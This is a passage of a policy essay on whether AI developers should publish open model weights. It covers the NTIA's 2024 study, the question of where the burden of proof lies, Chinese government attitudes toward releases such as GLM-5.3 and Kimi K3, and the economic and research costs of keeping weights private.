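In July 2024, NTIA published the main official US study of open weights, which President Biden had requested in his 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA did not find enough evidence to justify restricting the models available then, or to rule out restrictions on later ones. It advised the government to collect evidence about open-weight models, assess it against agreed warning signs, and be ready to act.

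President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged companies to publish open-weight models. Parts of NTIA's advice survived in practice, and CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are close to the monitoring it had in mind. But both developers were Chinese and released the weights within weeks of announcing the models, so the American government could measure the danger but not stop it. Monitoring works best when whoever does it can act between the warning and the release.

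NTIA and the Centre for Future Generations differ mainly over who has to produce the evidence. NTIA would leave weights open until somebody showed that the risk justified a limit. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre, would have the developer show that the release was safe enough. If a government could recall a model, it could follow NTIA and correct its mistakes later. Since it can't, putting the burden on the developer makes more sense for the most capable models. Applying the same requirement to the thousands of small models that appear every month would be expensive and prevent little harm.

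Özcan and colleagues also show what happens without a common standard. In 2025, Anthropic put extra protections on its hosted model Claude Opus 4 because it might help someone make biological or other weapons. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on a set of general benchmarks, which meant that anyone could download a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic was restricting. General benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the scores don't prove that R1 was more dangerous.

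China's government has more influence over the strongest open-weight models than any other government, because Chinese companies make them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and ended with a warning about loss of control. Some people took the call for openness as approval of open weights whatever the risk. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, disagrees. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

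The Chinese government could stop a domestic company from publishing model weights, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change its position, since the state already monitors the platforms that anyone would need to reach a large audience. A cyberattack on important Chinese systems or a demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might change it. Even then, the government might require safeguards such as filtered training data instead of banning publication. Officials may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, because their models are about six months ahead. That would give the government time to block a release.

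Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Webster asked whether Chinese officials would accept an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. About two weeks later, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which is close to Mythos Preview in capability. Beijing's limit on cyber abilities, whatever it is, seems to be higher than that. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cautions that the government's support for open weights is not guaranteed to continue.

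Chinese companies have started to set their own limits, including DeepSeek's policy and Z.ai's two-week delay. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks. If those measures consist of training added after the main training, malicious users who have the weights can probably reverse them.

### What it costs to hold back

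The benefit of 10 a year in the example stands for several things people lose when a developer keeps its weights private. One is a wider distribution of power. Thinking Machines, which has built its business partly on open models, argues that without strong open models, the skill of training and running AI could be concentrated in a few laboratories. Everyone else would be less able to understand, adapt or govern the technology. The people who control a hosted model would also decide what it will and won't do for everyone who uses it.

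Researchers need weights both to repeat old experiments and to develop the defences that later releases will depend on. Nobody could have run TamperBench on models reachable only through a chat window. A sandbox allows some of this work, but its owner sees what the researchers are doing and can change the terms of access.

Customers of hosted models depend on a handful of providers and can lose access because of a price rise, a bankruptcy or a government order, as Anthropic's customers did with Fable 5. According to DeepSeek's policy, the benefits of open weights include less reliance on any single point of failure and the ability to keep data on local machines. Open weights don't remove dependence altogether. Stanford HAI expects the wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models to change which countries rely on which for technology. If DeepSeek began to keep its best models private, foreign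 companies that had built on its earlier ones would have to pay for the hosted version, switch to another model or fall behind.

All of this is hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but they found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models. A developer who applies the option-value example to a real decision will therefore have to guess the benefit as well as the harm. It can at least leave out benefits that an existing open model already provides, as it does with harms that an existing model already allows.

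Delay can also do damage that is hard to reverse. If the best models stay private for several years, companies may build their systems around two or three providers, and the people who know how to run their own models may find other work. A later release wouldn't quickly undo that. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies here too, and it is a reason to maintain open alternatives while people learn about the risks.

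A developer can do much of that without publishing its most capable model. It can release smaller or older models, help people use them, and pay for research access to the newest. Özcan and colleagues recommend focusing more on the adoption of existing open-weight models and less on releasing ever more powerful ones. Last year's model is often good enough for a bank's chatbot or a hospital's medical notes. It is less satisfactory for a security team whose attackers have a newer one, and that team would need vetted access to the developer's newest model while the weights stay private.
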